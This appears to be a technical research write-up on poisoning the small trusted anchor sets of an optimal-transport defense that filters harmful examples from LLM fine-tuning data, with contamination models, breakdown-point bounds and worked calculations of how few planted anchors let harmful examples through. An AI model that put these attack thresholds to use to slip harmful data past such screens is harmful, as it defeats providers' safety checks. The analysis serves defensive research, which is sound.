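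Random web text is therefore a poor route for an adversary, but providers rarely want random text and are more likely to search for examples that suit a task or a type of harm. An adversary can write text that matches the search. Quality filters may not help much. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that samples tuned for high quality scores can survive even heavy filtering.

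Some image datasets already grow by this kind of search. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the makers of DINOv2, an image model, started with between 1 and 10 million trusted images and searched 1.2 billion web images for similar ones. The final dataset had 142 million images, more than nine tenths of them from the web. The search used cosine similarity between embeddings, much as the push-pull method does. If a provider expanded 50 trusted anchors this way, an adversary would only need to place text close to one of them.

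Gupta and Passerone built a detector for poisoned images, but didn't measure how often planted images get through such a search. They trained and tested the detector on a pool of 500 normal and 500 altered images, and its best version classified every test image correctly. The alterations were strong enough to reduce another model's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 9%, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch subtler alterations or poisoned text.

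### Text and labels from other models

Providers that lack suitable examples can ask a language model to write them, but that model could be poisoned. Graf and colleagues tested a version of this risk by training small models on web text in which 0.1% of the tokens came from planted comments promoting one company over another. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without the poison. After ordinary instruction training, the preference was only 2.6 percentage points higher than in a clean model. Providers would normally use an instruction-trained model, so this kind of poison might have little effect on the anchors the model writes, though backdoors could behave differently.

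Mistakes by the model are a more immediate problem, especially when it also assigns the labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, label 1.25 million online comments. Haiku flagged 65.1% of the comments that human raters had considered toxic, but also 18.8% of the others. The raters considered only about 8% of the comments toxic, so by their standard a harmful set built from Haiku's flags would be almost 80% non-toxic (η), while a safe set built from the remaining comments would be only about 3% toxic (ε). The raters' labels contain errors too, so these figures measure disagreement and not just mistakes by Haiku.

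Human review can correct some of this. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-generated records of AI agents at work, used human reviewers to check every record after automatic filtering. The reviewers reversed five safe-or-unsafe verdicts, four of them from unsafe to safe. They also corrected finer labels, and the paper concluded that automatic filtering alone was not enough for those.

### Sets that change over time

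Providers have to update a harmful set as new attacks appear and a safe set when the customer's task changes. To keep bad samples out, a provider might accept only new anchors that resemble the existing ones, but an adversary can exploit that rule by shifting the set a little at a time.

Researchers worked on this problem in network security long before language models. Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied detectors that used recent traffic to learn what normal traffic looked like. An adversary could add a small amount of unusual traffic in each training period, and the detector would gradually begin to treat such traffic as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a simpler detector that accepts anything within a fixed distance of the centre of its past data, and calculated how far an adversary could move that centre.

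The same calculation applies to a reference set with $n$ anchors. Suppose that the provider accepts a new anchor if it lies within a distance $r$ of the set's centre, and that each new anchor replaces a randomly chosen old one. An adversary supplies a share $\nu$ of the new anchors, and the honest ones are centred on the original position. Let $D$ be the distance that the centre has moved in the adversary's direction, measured in units of $r$. The adversary does best by placing each anchor at the edge of the accepted region, which pulls the centre forward by $1/n$ on average. An honest anchor pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The expected change per new anchor is therefore

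$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)D}{n},$$

and the centre stops moving, on average, when

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An adversary who supplies 10% of the new anchors can move the centre by up to 0.11 of the radius, and one who supplies half can move it by up to a full radius. With 50 anchors and a 10% share, the centre gets halfway to its limit after about 38 additions. These limits hold only while the provider keeps accepting honest anchors. If the centre moves far enough that the rule starts rejecting them, the adversary's share of the accepted anchors rises and the centre can move further.

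Repeated updates help an adversary very little if they control only a small share of the anchors. If the provider assembled the set only once, an adversary who placed 10% of the anchors at the edge of the original region would move the centre by 0.10 of the radius, nearly as far as with repeated updates. With half of the anchors, the adversary would move the centre by half the radius in a single assembly and by the full radius with repeated updates.

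An adversary who supplies every new anchor can move the centre any distance. Each addition to a set of $n$ anchors moves it by $1/n$ of the radius, so 50 additions to a set of 50 move it by a full radius and 100 move it by two. An adversary could be the only source of new anchors if a provider refreshed a safe set using only the customer's latest data. This could also happen in part of a harmful set, since the first examples of a new attack may all come from the person who published it.

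The push-pull method compares whole distributions, not just their centres, so this limit doesn't apply to it directly. But the calculation shows that the relevant share is the adversary's share of recent additions, which can be much larger than its share of the original set.

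## What does it mean to contaminate a fraction of a reference set?

An adversary who controls 2% of a safe set may have posted text that the provider later sampled, or may have read the finished set and replaced some of its anchors. Robust statistics, the study of drawing conclusions from data with bad samples, uses different models for these cases. The same fraction can do more harm in some cases than in others.

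### Adding samples and replacing them

Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, describes the source that the anchors come from. If $Q$ is the distribution of genuine safe examples, the adversary picks any distribution $R$, and the provider unknowingly samples from

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,Q+\varepsilon R.$$

Each anchor is then bad with probability $\varepsilon$. $R$ could be one text repeated many times or thousands of different texts. The adversary can dilute the genuine examples but can't choose which of them the provider loses. For a harmful set with clean distribution $M$, the mixture is $(1-\eta)M+\eta R$.

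Most samples in Huber's model are completely clean. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, contrast this with contamination that shifts every sample slightly, as a biased sensor does. If a provider embedded its anchors with the wrong version of a model, all of them would be shifted, and counting bad anchors would not measure the shift.

Replacement contamination starts from a finished set instead. Xu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Wasserstein Filtering*, let the adversary inspect the whole dataset and then change up to a fixed share of it. For a safe set with anchors $s_1,\dots,s_{N_s}$, which the adversary turns into $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_{N_s}$, the only restriction is

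$$\#\{\,j:\tilde s_j\neq s_j\,\}\le \varepsilon N_s .$$

This adversary is stronger because they also choose which genuine anchors to remove. Suppose 3 of 50 anchors show how to answer an angry complaint. An adversary who can replace 6% of the set can remove all three. Under Huber contamination at the same rate, the set would keep 94% of its complaint examples on average.

### What the adversary knows

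Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, distinguish adversaries by what they know and what they can change. An oblivious adversary must commit to changes before anyone draws the sample, while an adaptive adversary sees the sample first. Someone who plants comments across the web is close to oblivious. A customer who knows which 50 of their examples became anchors is adaptive, and so is an employee who can edit the set.

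Seeing the sample helps an adversary most when the answer depends on a few data points. Suppose an analyst estimates the size of a catalogue from random draws. If the catalogue has 10,000 equally likely items, 500 draws will contain about 12 repeated pairs, and the analyst can work out the size from the number of repeats. An adversary who sees the draws can delete one from each pair, about 2.5% of the sample, and make the catalogue look far larger. An oblivious adversary can't do this without knowing which items will repeat. Blanc and Valiant prove a general version of this result for adversaries who remove samples. The number of draws needed grows roughly with the square root of the catalogue's size if the adversary is oblivious, but roughly in proportion to the size if the adversary is adaptive.

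More encouragingly, their main theorem shows that a defender can cancel the adversary's advantage of seeing the sample by collecting a much larger pool and using a random part of it that the adversary could not predict. A pool that grows as $n^4$ is sufficient to yield $n$ samples. For 50 anchors, $n^4$ is 6.25 million, and the full formula multiplies this by further terms for accuracy. A smaller pool may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no protection to a provider that has only 50 verified examples. That provider should plan for an adaptive adversary unless it can keep the choice of anchors secret until the set is final.

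### From fractions to counts

The same percentage limit can allow an adversary to change very different numbers of anchors, depending on the size of the reference set. One anchor is 2% of a 50-item set but 0.02% of a 5,000-item set. Under replacement contamination, a 1% limit would allow an adversary to change 50 anchors in the larger set and none in the smaller one, because half an anchor rounds down to zero.

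Under Huber contamination the number of bad anchors is random. If a share $q$ of the source pool is bad and the provider draws $N$ anchors independently, the number of bad ones follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(\text{at least one bad anchor})=1-(1-q)^N.$$

| Bad share of the pool | Chance of a bad anchor among 50 | Average number among 50 | Average number among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
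| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.39 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2% | 0.64 | 1 | 100 |
| 7% | 0.97 | 3.5 | 350 |

The last row is close to the rate of labelling errors that Zhu and colleagues estimated for BeaverTails.

A small set rarely has the same contamination fraction as its pool. When 1% of the pool is bad, a set of 50 has no bad anchors about 60% of the time, one (2%) about 31% of the time, and two or more (at least 4%) about 9% of the time. A set of 5,000 usually has between 36 and 64 bad anchors, or 0.7% to 1.3%. A guarantee that holds at 1% would roughly apply to the large set, but it would not cover the small one about 40% of the time.

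An oblivious adversary will probably miss a particular customer's small safe set, but has better odds of contaminating at least one set among many. If a provider drew separate safe sets of 50 for 1,000 customers from this pool, about 395 of the sets would contain at least one bad anchor. These figures assume random draws, so they don't apply to a provider that searches for text resembling its existing anchors.

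### The breakdown point

The breakdown point measures how much contamination an estimate can withstand. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give the standard definition for a finite sample. If $T(x)$ is the estimate from $n$ clean samples, and $y$ is a copy of the data with at most $k$ samples replaced, the breakdown point is

$$\frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{k:\ \sup_{y}\,|T(y)-T(x)|=\infty\Big\}.$$

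In words, it is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to push the estimate as far as they like.

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and median of 3. Replacing the 5 with 1,000 raises the mean to 202 but leaves the median at 3. Replacing the 4 with 1,000 as well still leaves the median at 3, but a third such replacement moves it to 1,000. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$ because replacing a single sample can move it arbitrarily far, while the median has a breakdown point of about 1/2. With 50 anchors, an attacker needs to plant one sample to break the mean and 25 to break the median.

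Throwing out outliers before taking a mean protects it less well when the data are embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) shows that various estimators of this kind have breakdown points of at most $1/(d+1)$ in $d$ dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions, the limit is 0.025%, or about one anchor in 4,000. Other estimators avoid this limit. The spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples, has a breakdown point of 1/2 in any number of dimensions.

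### Why the limit is one half

Suppose A and B are any two clean sets of 50 anchors. An adversary who starts with A can replace 25 of its anchors with 25 from B. An adversary who starts with B can keep those same 25 and replace the rest with the 25 anchors from A that the first adversary kept. Both end up with the same mixed set, so a provider who sees only that set can't know whether A or B was the clean one. Huber contamination has the same limit, because an equal mixture of two distributions could be either of them with half its mass contaminated.

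Davies and Gather give the example of a data set containing 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 101.3, 101.5 and 101.8. The genuine values may be the three low ones, with copies planted 100 higher, or the three high ones, with copies planted 100 lower. The true centre is near 1.5 in the first case and near 101.5 in the second, so any single estimate is at least 50 away from the true centre in one of them.

The argument assumes the provider has no other evidence. A provider that knew genuine values were always below 10 could ignore the upper group. Davies and Gather note that prior knowledge of the possible range can raise the breakdown point to 1. For a reference set, the extra evidence might be a record of who supplied each anchor, or a careful reading of a few anchors. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) mentions another option for mostly bad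 data, called list-decodable learning. This method returns several candidate answers, at least one of which should be close to the truth, so the provider would still need outside evidence to choose among them.

### Below one half

Estimates get worse well before contamination reaches one half. An adversary who can replace $k$ anchors can make any two sets that differ in up to $2k$ anchors look identical. For example, if 5 of 50 anchors may have been replaced, the provider can't distinguish between clean sets that differ in up to 10 anchors.

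Peng and Neykov (October 2026) calculate how quickly the unavoidable error grows as contamination approaches one half. Their adversary knows the true mean, the clean data and the estimator, and replaces $k$ of $N$ samples. They prove that estimating the mean is then at least about as hard as estimating it from $N-2k$ clean samples. Roughly, each replacement removes a genuine sample and adds a false one that cancels out another genuine one. With 50 anchors, one bad anchor leaves the equivalent of about 48 clean ones at best, 5 leave 40, 20 leave 10, and 24 leave 2.

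For normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and $\varepsilon=k/N$, the squared error of the best possible estimator is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N(1-2\varepsilon)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\varepsilon^2\ln\frac{e}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error from the reduced number of samples. It is 5 times its clean value when 40% of the samples are bad and 50 times when 49% are. The second term is the bias the adversary can cause no matter how large the sample is. It grows from about $0.012\sigma^2$ at 10% contamination to $0.42\sigma^2$ at 40% and $1.2\sigma^2$ at 49%.

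For a small safe set, the first term is far larger. With 50 anchors in 4,000 dimensions, it is $80\sigma^2$ before any contamination. A small set therefore gives a poor estimate of the centre of its distribution even when it is clean, and planted anchors make it equivalent to an even smaller set.

These rates describe the best estimator for an idealised problem. Embeddings don't vary equally in every direction, and the push-pull method compares whole distributions rather than just their means. Peng and Neykov point out that the argument behind the $N-2k$ rule doesn't depend on normally distributed data, so a similar rule may hold for other comparisons.

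### Genuine subgroups that look planted

A similar argument applies to much smaller amounts of contamination. Suppose a provider observes the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)Q+\varepsilon R$. An adversary may have added $R$ to the clean distribution $Q$, or the whole mixture may be clean, with $R$ a small but genuine part of the customer's task. The data are the same in both cases, so a rule that ignores $R$ in the first case also ignores it in the second.

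For example, two of the 50 anchors for a customer-service model might be in Welsh. A rule that drops the most unusual 4% of anchors would probably drop these two, whether an adversary planted them or the company has Welsh-speaking customers. If they were genuine, the Welsh examples in the fine-tuning set would lose their closest anchors. The screen might then discard these useful examples, which is the adversary's second goal.

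*Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2023) uses the simplest version of this pair to prove a limit on how accurately transport distances can be estimated. In one case all the genuine mass is at a point $x$, and in the other a share $\varepsilon$ of it is at a second point $y$. The transport distance between the two distributions is $\varepsilon$ times the distance from $x$ to $y$. If $\varepsilon$ is 4% and the points are 0.5 apart, that distance is 0.02, so any estimate of the distance to a set located entirely at $x$ is wrong by at least 0.01 in one of the cases.

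A rule that tolerates more contamination will also miss larger genuine groups. Examining the anchors more closely can help only if it adds information that the embeddings don't contain, such as where a text came from.

### Overall and local fractions

A low contamination fraction for the whole set can hide a high one around a single topic. Suppose that a topic accounts for a share $p$ of the set. If an adversary replaces anchors on other topics with planted ones on this topic, up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the whole set, the bad share within the topic becomes

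$$\varepsilon_{\text{local}}=\frac{\varepsilon}{p+\varepsilon}.$$

If planted anchors make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reference set and replace anchors on a topic that made up a fraction $p$, their share of that topic's anchors is $\varepsilon/p$. For example, if a harmful set of 5,000 has 50 anchors about one kind of fraud, 50 planted anchors on that fraud are 1% of the total. They make up half of the anchors on that fraud if the original 50 stay in the set, and all of them if they replace the originals.

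Even a reference set designed to cover many topics can have only a few examples of each. DataShield uses five unsafe references per category, so one bad reference is 1% of the whole set but 20% of its category, and three in the same category are a majority of it.

An adversary can sometimes remove a topic entirely without seeing the set. Blanc and Valiant also define an oblivious adversary who removes part of the source distribution before sampling starts. If the limit is 1%, this adversary can delete every example of a topic that makes up 1% of the source. Huber contamination doesn't allow this, because it only adds samples.

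The local fraction of planted anchors matters most for methods that evaluate an example by its neighbours. If planted anchors outnumbered genuine ones around a topic, a nearest-neighbour check like the one Zhu and colleagues ran on BeaverTails could flag the genuine labels as mistakes. A defense that compares whole distributions relies less on nearby examples, but a planted anchor still mainly affects the fine-tuning examples close to it.

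### A distorted distance or a changed decision

An adversary can subvert a reference set by making the measured distance between datasets badly wrong, or by changing the decision about a few chosen examples. The breakdown point concerns only the most extreme form of the first attack, in which the error is unbounded.

The push-pull method shows why this is a problem. Its transport distance can't exceed 2 because cosine distance can't, so by the formal definition the method never breaks down, even if an adversary plants every anchor. Davies and Gather make a similar point by clipping an estimator to a fixed range, which gives it a breakdown point of 1 whatever its other flaws.

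Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, ask a more useful question, which is how many samples an adversary must replace to move an estimate by a chosen amount $t$:

$$\mathrm{BP}_t=\frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{m:\ \sup_{y}\,|T(y)-T(x)|\ge t\Big\},$$

where $y$ now differs from the clean data in at most $m$ places. Consider a simple screen that scores each example by its average cosine distance to the anchors. Replacing one of 50 anchors changes this average by at most $2/50=0.04$, so moving it by 0.4 takes at least 10 anchors.

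An adversary can change a decision with far fewer anchors. Suppose a harmful example and a useful one compete for the last place in the training set, and the useful one is closer to the 50 anchors by 0.01 on average. The adversary replaces an anchor that was equally far from both with one that is 0.6 closer to the harmful example than to the useful one. This changes the difference between the two averages by $0.6/50=0.012$, which is enough to reverse the decision. If the useful example had been ahead by 0.1, the adversary would have needed nine such anchors. In a set of 5,000, reversing even the 0.01 gap would take 84.

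Ke and Avella Medina found the same pattern in statistical tests. They drew samples of 500 to 2,000 from normal distributions and tested whether the true mean was zero. When a test concluded that it wasn't, they calculated the share of the data an adversary would have to replace to reverse that conclusion. The share rose as the true mean moved away from zero. In a screen that keeps a fixed number of examples, an example near the cutoff is equivalent to a test where the true mean is close to zero. An adversary who only needs some harmful examples to get through can concentrate on the ones near the cutoff.

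Decisions can be this fragile even when none of the data looks unusual. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) reports that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse the sign and significance of many estimated treatment effects, including some from a large trial of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme. The sensitive results didn't always involve extreme outliers. A provider that finds no unusual anchors in its safe set therefore can't conclude that its decisions would stay the same if one or two anchors were removed.

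## How far can a few bad samples move an optimal transport comparison?

In an optimal transport comparison, every anchor has to receive its full share of the mass. If an adversary plants one anchor in a safe set of 50, 2% of the mass has to go to it, wherever it lies. This can change the result by any amount with ordinary distances, but only slightly with the cosine distance that the push-pull method uses. However, the method selects data by weight, and a planted anchor can redirect weight even when the total distance hardly changes.

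### Distances with no upper limit

Suppose every sample in a fine-tuning set and all 50 anchors in a safe set lie at the same point, so the transport distance between the sets is 0. An adversary then moves one anchor a distance $D$ away. The other 49 still match exactly, but 2% of the mass has to travel $D$, so the transport distance becomes $0.02D$. This is 0.2 if the anchor is 10 units away and 20 if it is 1,000 units away. In general, moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the mass a distance $D$ away adds about $\varepsilon D$.

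Nietert and colleagues point out that the ordinary Wasserstein distance can grow without limit however small the fraction $\varepsilon$ of bad samples is, because the transport plan has to satisfy the mass constraints exactly. A single bad sample can therefore shift the distance arbitrarily far, just as it can shift the mean.

The version known as $W_2$, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root, is even more sensitive. In the same example it equals $\sqrt{0.02}\,D\approx 0.14D$, about seven times as much. In a separate paper also called *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Guha and colleagues (2021) note that one well-chosen outlier can increase $W_2$ by any amount.

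Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Inference via robust optimal transportation*, measured the effect of one bad sample. They drew 1,000 values from a standard normal distribution, replaced one with a value $x$, and computed the distance between the original and altered samples. The ordinary optimal transport distance kept growing as $x$ moved away from zero. They also tried a version that caps how much moving one unit of mass can add to the distance. It rose at first and then stayed flat at one thousandth of the cap, because the altered value carried one thousandth of the mass.

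### Cosine distance has a built-in cap

Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so it limits the damage without any added cap. To see why, take the best transport plan for a clean safe set of 50, and suppose that an adversary replaces one anchor. The provider could keep the old plan for the other 49 and send the remaining 2% of the mass to the planted anchor instead of the old one. The redirected mass costs at most 2 per unit, so the total rises by at most $0.02\times 2=0.04$. The best new plan costs no more than this one. The same argument in reverse shows that the total can't fall by more than 0.04 either. If $Q'$ is a contaminated version of the safe set $Q$, and the two differ in a share $\varepsilon$ of their mass, then

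$$|\mathrm{OT}(P,Q')-\mathrm{OT}(P,Q)|\le 2\varepsilon .$$

The bound is tight. If all the embeddings point one way and the planted anchor points the opposite way, the distance rises from 0 to exactly 0.04.

Mathematicians usually prove this kind of bound with duality, which also gives a more precise answer. Every transport problem has an equivalent problem about prices,

$$\mathrm{OT}(P,Q)=\max_{u,v}\ \sum_i a_i u_i+\sum_j b_j v_j\quad\text{with}\quad u_i+v_j\le C_{ij},$$

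where $v_j$ is the price of delivering a unit of mass to anchor $j$. At the best prices, $v_j$ is the smallest value of $C_{ij}-u_i$ over all the fine-tuning examples. The prices of two anchors can therefore differ by no more than the largest difference between their costs from the same example. With cosine distance, this difference is at most 2, and changing where a share $\varepsilon$ of the mass goes changes the total by at most $2\varepsilon$.

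Cheryala, Alaya and Bouzebda (2026), in *Mutually c-Conjugate Potentials in Multimarginal Optimal Transport*, prove a general bound of this form, in which the change is at most the range of the prices times the share of mass that differs. They study transport among three or more distributions, but the same argument works for two. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (2022) shows that the prices for two distributions can always be bounded when the cost is bounded. Neither result requires the cost to be a true distance, which matters here because cosine distance violates the triangle inequality. Two 45-degree steps have a cosine distance of 0.29 each, while the direct 90-degree step has a distance of 1.

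Cheryala and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for small changes. For cosine distance, the bound implies that replacing an anchor with one at distance $c$ from it changes the total by at most $\sqrt{2c}/N_s$. If a planted anchor is within 0.02 of the one it replaces, the total for a set of 50 anchors changes by at most 0.004.

The push-pull objective gives each of its two distances a weight of one half, so contamination can change the objective by at most $\varepsilon+\eta$. One bad safe anchor in 50 adds at most 0.02 to that change, and one bad harmful anchor in 5,000 adds at most 0.0002.

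### The total and the weights

These bounds are less reassuring than they look because the push-pull method selects examples by their weights and doesn't use the total distance to accept or reject a dataset. A defender therefore needs to know how much of the weight a planted anchor can redirect.

For the pull term alone, the exact answer is simple. The push-pull paper doesn't work it out, but it follows directly from the constraints. A transport plan normally has to match both the weights of the fine-tuning examples and the mass of the anchors. When the weights are free, the first constraint disappears, since any plan that gives each anchor its share also defines a valid set of weights. Each anchor can then take its mass from the closest example, regardless of the others:

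$$\min_w \mathrm{OT}(P(w),Q)=\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\min_i C_{ij}.$$

Replacing one anchor changes one term of this sum. The other anchors keep their nearest examples, so if a share $\varepsilon$ of the anchors is bad, they can redirect at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight.

Suppose the fine-tuning examples lie at 0, 1 and 2, and the safe anchors at 1, 2 and 3. The nearest examples to the anchors are 1, 2 and 2, so the best weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the remaining distance is 1/3. If an adversary replaces the anchor at 3 with one at −5, its nearest example is at 0, so all three weights become 1/3 and the distance rises to 5/3. Moving the planted anchor to −5,000 would raise the distance to about 1,667 but leave the weights unchanged.

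The total distance is therefore a poor measure of the damage. With ordinary distance, an extreme anchor can make the total enormous while redirecting only its own share of the weight. With cosine distance, an anchor can redirect just as much weight while changing the total by 0.04 or less. A provider that monitored the total for tampering could easily miss the cosine case.

*TSDS* (Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas, 2024) proves a similar result for a method that selects training data for a particular task. The method also uses transport to match a large collection to a few trusted examples, though it isn't a safety defense. It adds a penalty for concentrating on too few candidates. With the simplest penalty, the best solution spreads each trusted example's mass evenly over its $K$ nearest candidates.

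One of Liu and colleagues' tasks, answering questions in several languages, had only nine trusted examples, so each one determined where 11% of the probability went. When the method drew 1% of a collection of 270,000 examples, each trusted example accounted for about 300 of the 2,700 draws on average. Llama-2-7B scored 55.4 on the task after training on the selected data, compared with 52.7 after training on the whole collection. But one bad example among the nine would have had a large effect, and Liu and colleagues warn that the selection can exaggerate biases in the trusted examples.

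A bad trusted example can also affect TSDS indirectly. All trusted examples share the same $K$, which depends on distances from every one of them, so one unusual example can change how widely the others spread their mass. The version Liu and colleagues used in their experiments gives less weight to near-duplicates only among the candidates, so if an adversary planted five copies of the same text in the trusted set, each copy would keep its full share.

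### One anchor in 50 or in 5,000

In the experiments in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, each of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples starts with a weight of 0.0002. Each of the 50 safe anchors has a weight of 0.02, as much as 100 of these examples, while each of the 5,000 harmful anchors has the same weight as a single example.

| Anchors in the set | Mass of one anchor | Equivalent number of fine-tuning examples |
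|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 500 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 1 |

An adversary would have to plant 100 harmful anchors to control as much mass as one safe anchor. The smallest safe sets are the most vulnerable to poisoning. Ten safe anchors were nearly enough for good results in the push-pull experiments, but each anchor in a set that small carries as much mass as all 500 harmful examples in the fine-tuning set.

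A simplified case shows how this mass could affect selection. Suppose that the harmful examples form one tight group and the useful examples another. Clean safe anchors spread their mass evenly over the useful group, and planted ones spread theirs evenly over the harmful group. Each harmful example then has a weight of $\varepsilon/(hN_c)$, and each useful one has a weight of $(1-\varepsilon)/((1-h)N_c)$. The harmful examples rank higher when

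$$\varepsilon>h .$$

When 10% of the fine-tuning set is harmful, planting five of the 50 anchors gives harmful and useful examples equal weight. With six, each harmful example has a weight of 0.00024 and each useful one 0.000196, so all 500 harmful examples rank in the top 4,000. With four, the method discards all 500 harmful examples.

This threshold is lower when there are fewer harmful examples to let through. If only 1% of the fine-tuning set is harmful, one planted anchor is enough to put all 50 harmful examples at the top. An adversary could also promote only some of a larger group. In the dataset with 500 harmful examples, one planted anchor that spread its mass over 91 of them would give each a slightly higher weight than a useful example. Those 91 would make up 2.3% of the 4,000 examples the method keeps, about half the 5% share that was enough to increase harmful responses in Entesari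 and Fazlyab's experiments.

Real data doesn't form two neat groups, and this calculation has errors in both directions. An attack could be easier than it suggests, because useful examples vary in weight and a harmful one only has to outrank the lowest fifth of the dataset to get through. But a planted anchor may give much of its mass to useful examples, which would make the attack harder.

### What the exact solution leaves out

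The push-pull method only approximates the exact solution, because it smooths the transport plans and stops after a limited number of training steps. Both choices change how much influence a planted anchor has.

Smoothing spreads an anchor's mass over many examples, including distant ones. Suppose a planted anchor is at a cosine distance of 0.1 from 100 harmful examples and 0.4 from the other 4,900. At the published setting, and before the algorithm rescales the plan, each harmful example gets about 20 times as much of the anchor's mass as each of the others. But the others still get 71% of the total because there are so many of them. If they were at a distance of 0.7 instead, they would get only 11%. Smoothing also sends some of the clean anchors' mass to harmful examples.

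Smoothing also complicates the bound on the total. *Lower Complexity Adaptation for Empirical Entropic Optimal Transport* (2023) derives a stability bound for smoothed transport with a bounded cost, but the push-pull objective uses the smoothed plan and leaves the entropy term out of the total. The cost of this plan can exceed the exact minimum by up to $0.1\times\ln 50\approx 0.39$, so the limit of 0.04 strictly applies only to exact transport.

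The small batches spread a planted anchor's influence further, because the anchor can take mass only from the 200 fine-tuning examples in the current batch. If 100 harmful examples resemble the anchor, a batch contains four of them on average, and about 98% of batches contain at least one. If only ten resemble it, about two thirds of batches contain none, and the anchor's mass goes to the closest other examples. The anchor therefore works more consistently when the fine-tuning set contains many examples like it.

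The learned weights in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* show that the method stops well short of the exact solution. With the pull alone and clean anchors, the exact solution would give weight to a harmful example only if it was the closest example to some safe anchor. In practice, harmful examples in the single-term versions had an average weight of 0.86 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 is about average. They kept almost 9% of the total weight, down from 10% at the start, so all 50 anchors together had moved only a little over 1% of the total weight away from them. The pull-only ranking still caught most of the harmful examples.

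One anchor would probably move much less weight than its 2% limit in such a short optimisation. But a small change can lift a harmful example over the cutoff, so the limit on redirected weight doesn't limit how many harmful examples get through.

The push term removes even the limit that weight places on a bad sample's influence. Cheryala and colleagues prove that the transport distance is convex in the distributions it compares. The pull term alone therefore has no separate minima, but the push term subtracts a convex function, which can create several. A small change to the harmful set can then move the best solution from one minimum to another.

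Suppose there are two fine-tuning examples, at −1 and 1, and all the safe anchors are at 0. The pull is then the same for any weights. If 2,501 harmful anchors are at −0.5 and 2,499 are at 0.5, the best solution gives all the weight to the example at 1, which is slightly further from the harmful set on average. If an adversary moves two harmful anchors (0.04% of the set) from −0.5 to 0.5, all the weight goes to the example at −1 instead.

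This case requires the two examples to be almost perfectly balanced, and the real method starts from equal weights and stops long before it reaches such an extreme. A single harmful anchor among 5,000 would usually have very little effect. But with the push included, there is no general guarantee that a planted anchor can redirect at most its own share of the weight.

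## How much protection do outlier-robust Wasserstein distances give?

Outlier-robust Wasserstein distances ignore a small share of the mass, so they work well against a few bad samples that lie far from everything else. They protect a safe set much less against a planted anchor, because an anchor has to lie close to the harmful examples it lets through, where trimming tends not to remove it.

### Trimming mass before the comparison

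The trimmed distance of Nietert and colleagues removes a share ε of the mass from each distribution, rescales the rest, and takes the Wasserstein distance between the two remainders. Of all the ways to remove that mass, it uses the one that makes the distance smallest:

$$W_p^{\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\min_{P',\,Q'}\ W_p\!\left(\frac{P'}{1-\varepsilon},\ \frac{Q'}{1-\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $P'$ and $Q'$ are the parts of $P$ and $Q$ that remain. $W_p$ averages the $p$-th power of the distances moved and then takes the $p$-th root, so $W_1$ is the ordinary transport distance.

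If an adversary moves one of 50 safe anchors a distance $D$ away from the other samples, which all coincide, the ordinary distance is $0.02D$. With ε at 2%, the trimmed distance drops that anchor and is zero for any $D$.

Duality shows why this works. When the cost is an ordinary distance, a single function $f$, called the potential, can supply the prices on both sides of the transport problem. The only restriction is that $f$ can't change faster than the distance between points. For $p=1$, the trimmed distance satisfies

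$$(1-\varepsilon)\,W_1^{\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\max_{f}\ \Big[\operatorname{mean}_P f-\operatorname{mean}_Q f-\varepsilon\,(\max f-\min f)\Big].$$

Without the last term, this is the usual dual. In the example, the best potential for the ordinary distance falls by $D$ between the main group and the moved anchor. This adds $0.02D$ to the difference in means, but it also makes the range of $f$ equal to $D$, so the penalty subtracts $0.02D$. At the best potential, the trimmed mass lies only where $f$ reaches its maximum or minimum, so an analyst can also use $f$ to see which samples the distance has ignored.

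The penalty is easy to add to existing software. Nietert and colleagues added it to an image generator by changing one line of code. They set ε to 25% and trained the generator on a mixture of 80% handwritten digits and 20% random noise. The modified generator produced mostly clean digits, and a similar change worked for photographs of faces mixed with digits. In both cases the outliers looked nothing like the clean data.

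### The best possible error

No method can remove the effect of contamination completely. Suppose that for some $q$ larger than $p$, the average $q$-th power of the distance from a central point is at most $M^q$ in both clean distributions. A larger $q$ allows fewer extreme samples. Nietert and colleagues prove that the best possible estimate of $W_p$ then has a worst-case error of order

$$M\,\varepsilon^{1/p-1/q}$$

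for contamination up to any fixed level below the general limit of one half. With $p=1$ and 2% contamination, this is about $0.14M$ for $q=2$ and $0.05M$ for $q=4$, and it approaches $0.02M$ for data that never strays further than $M$ from the centre.

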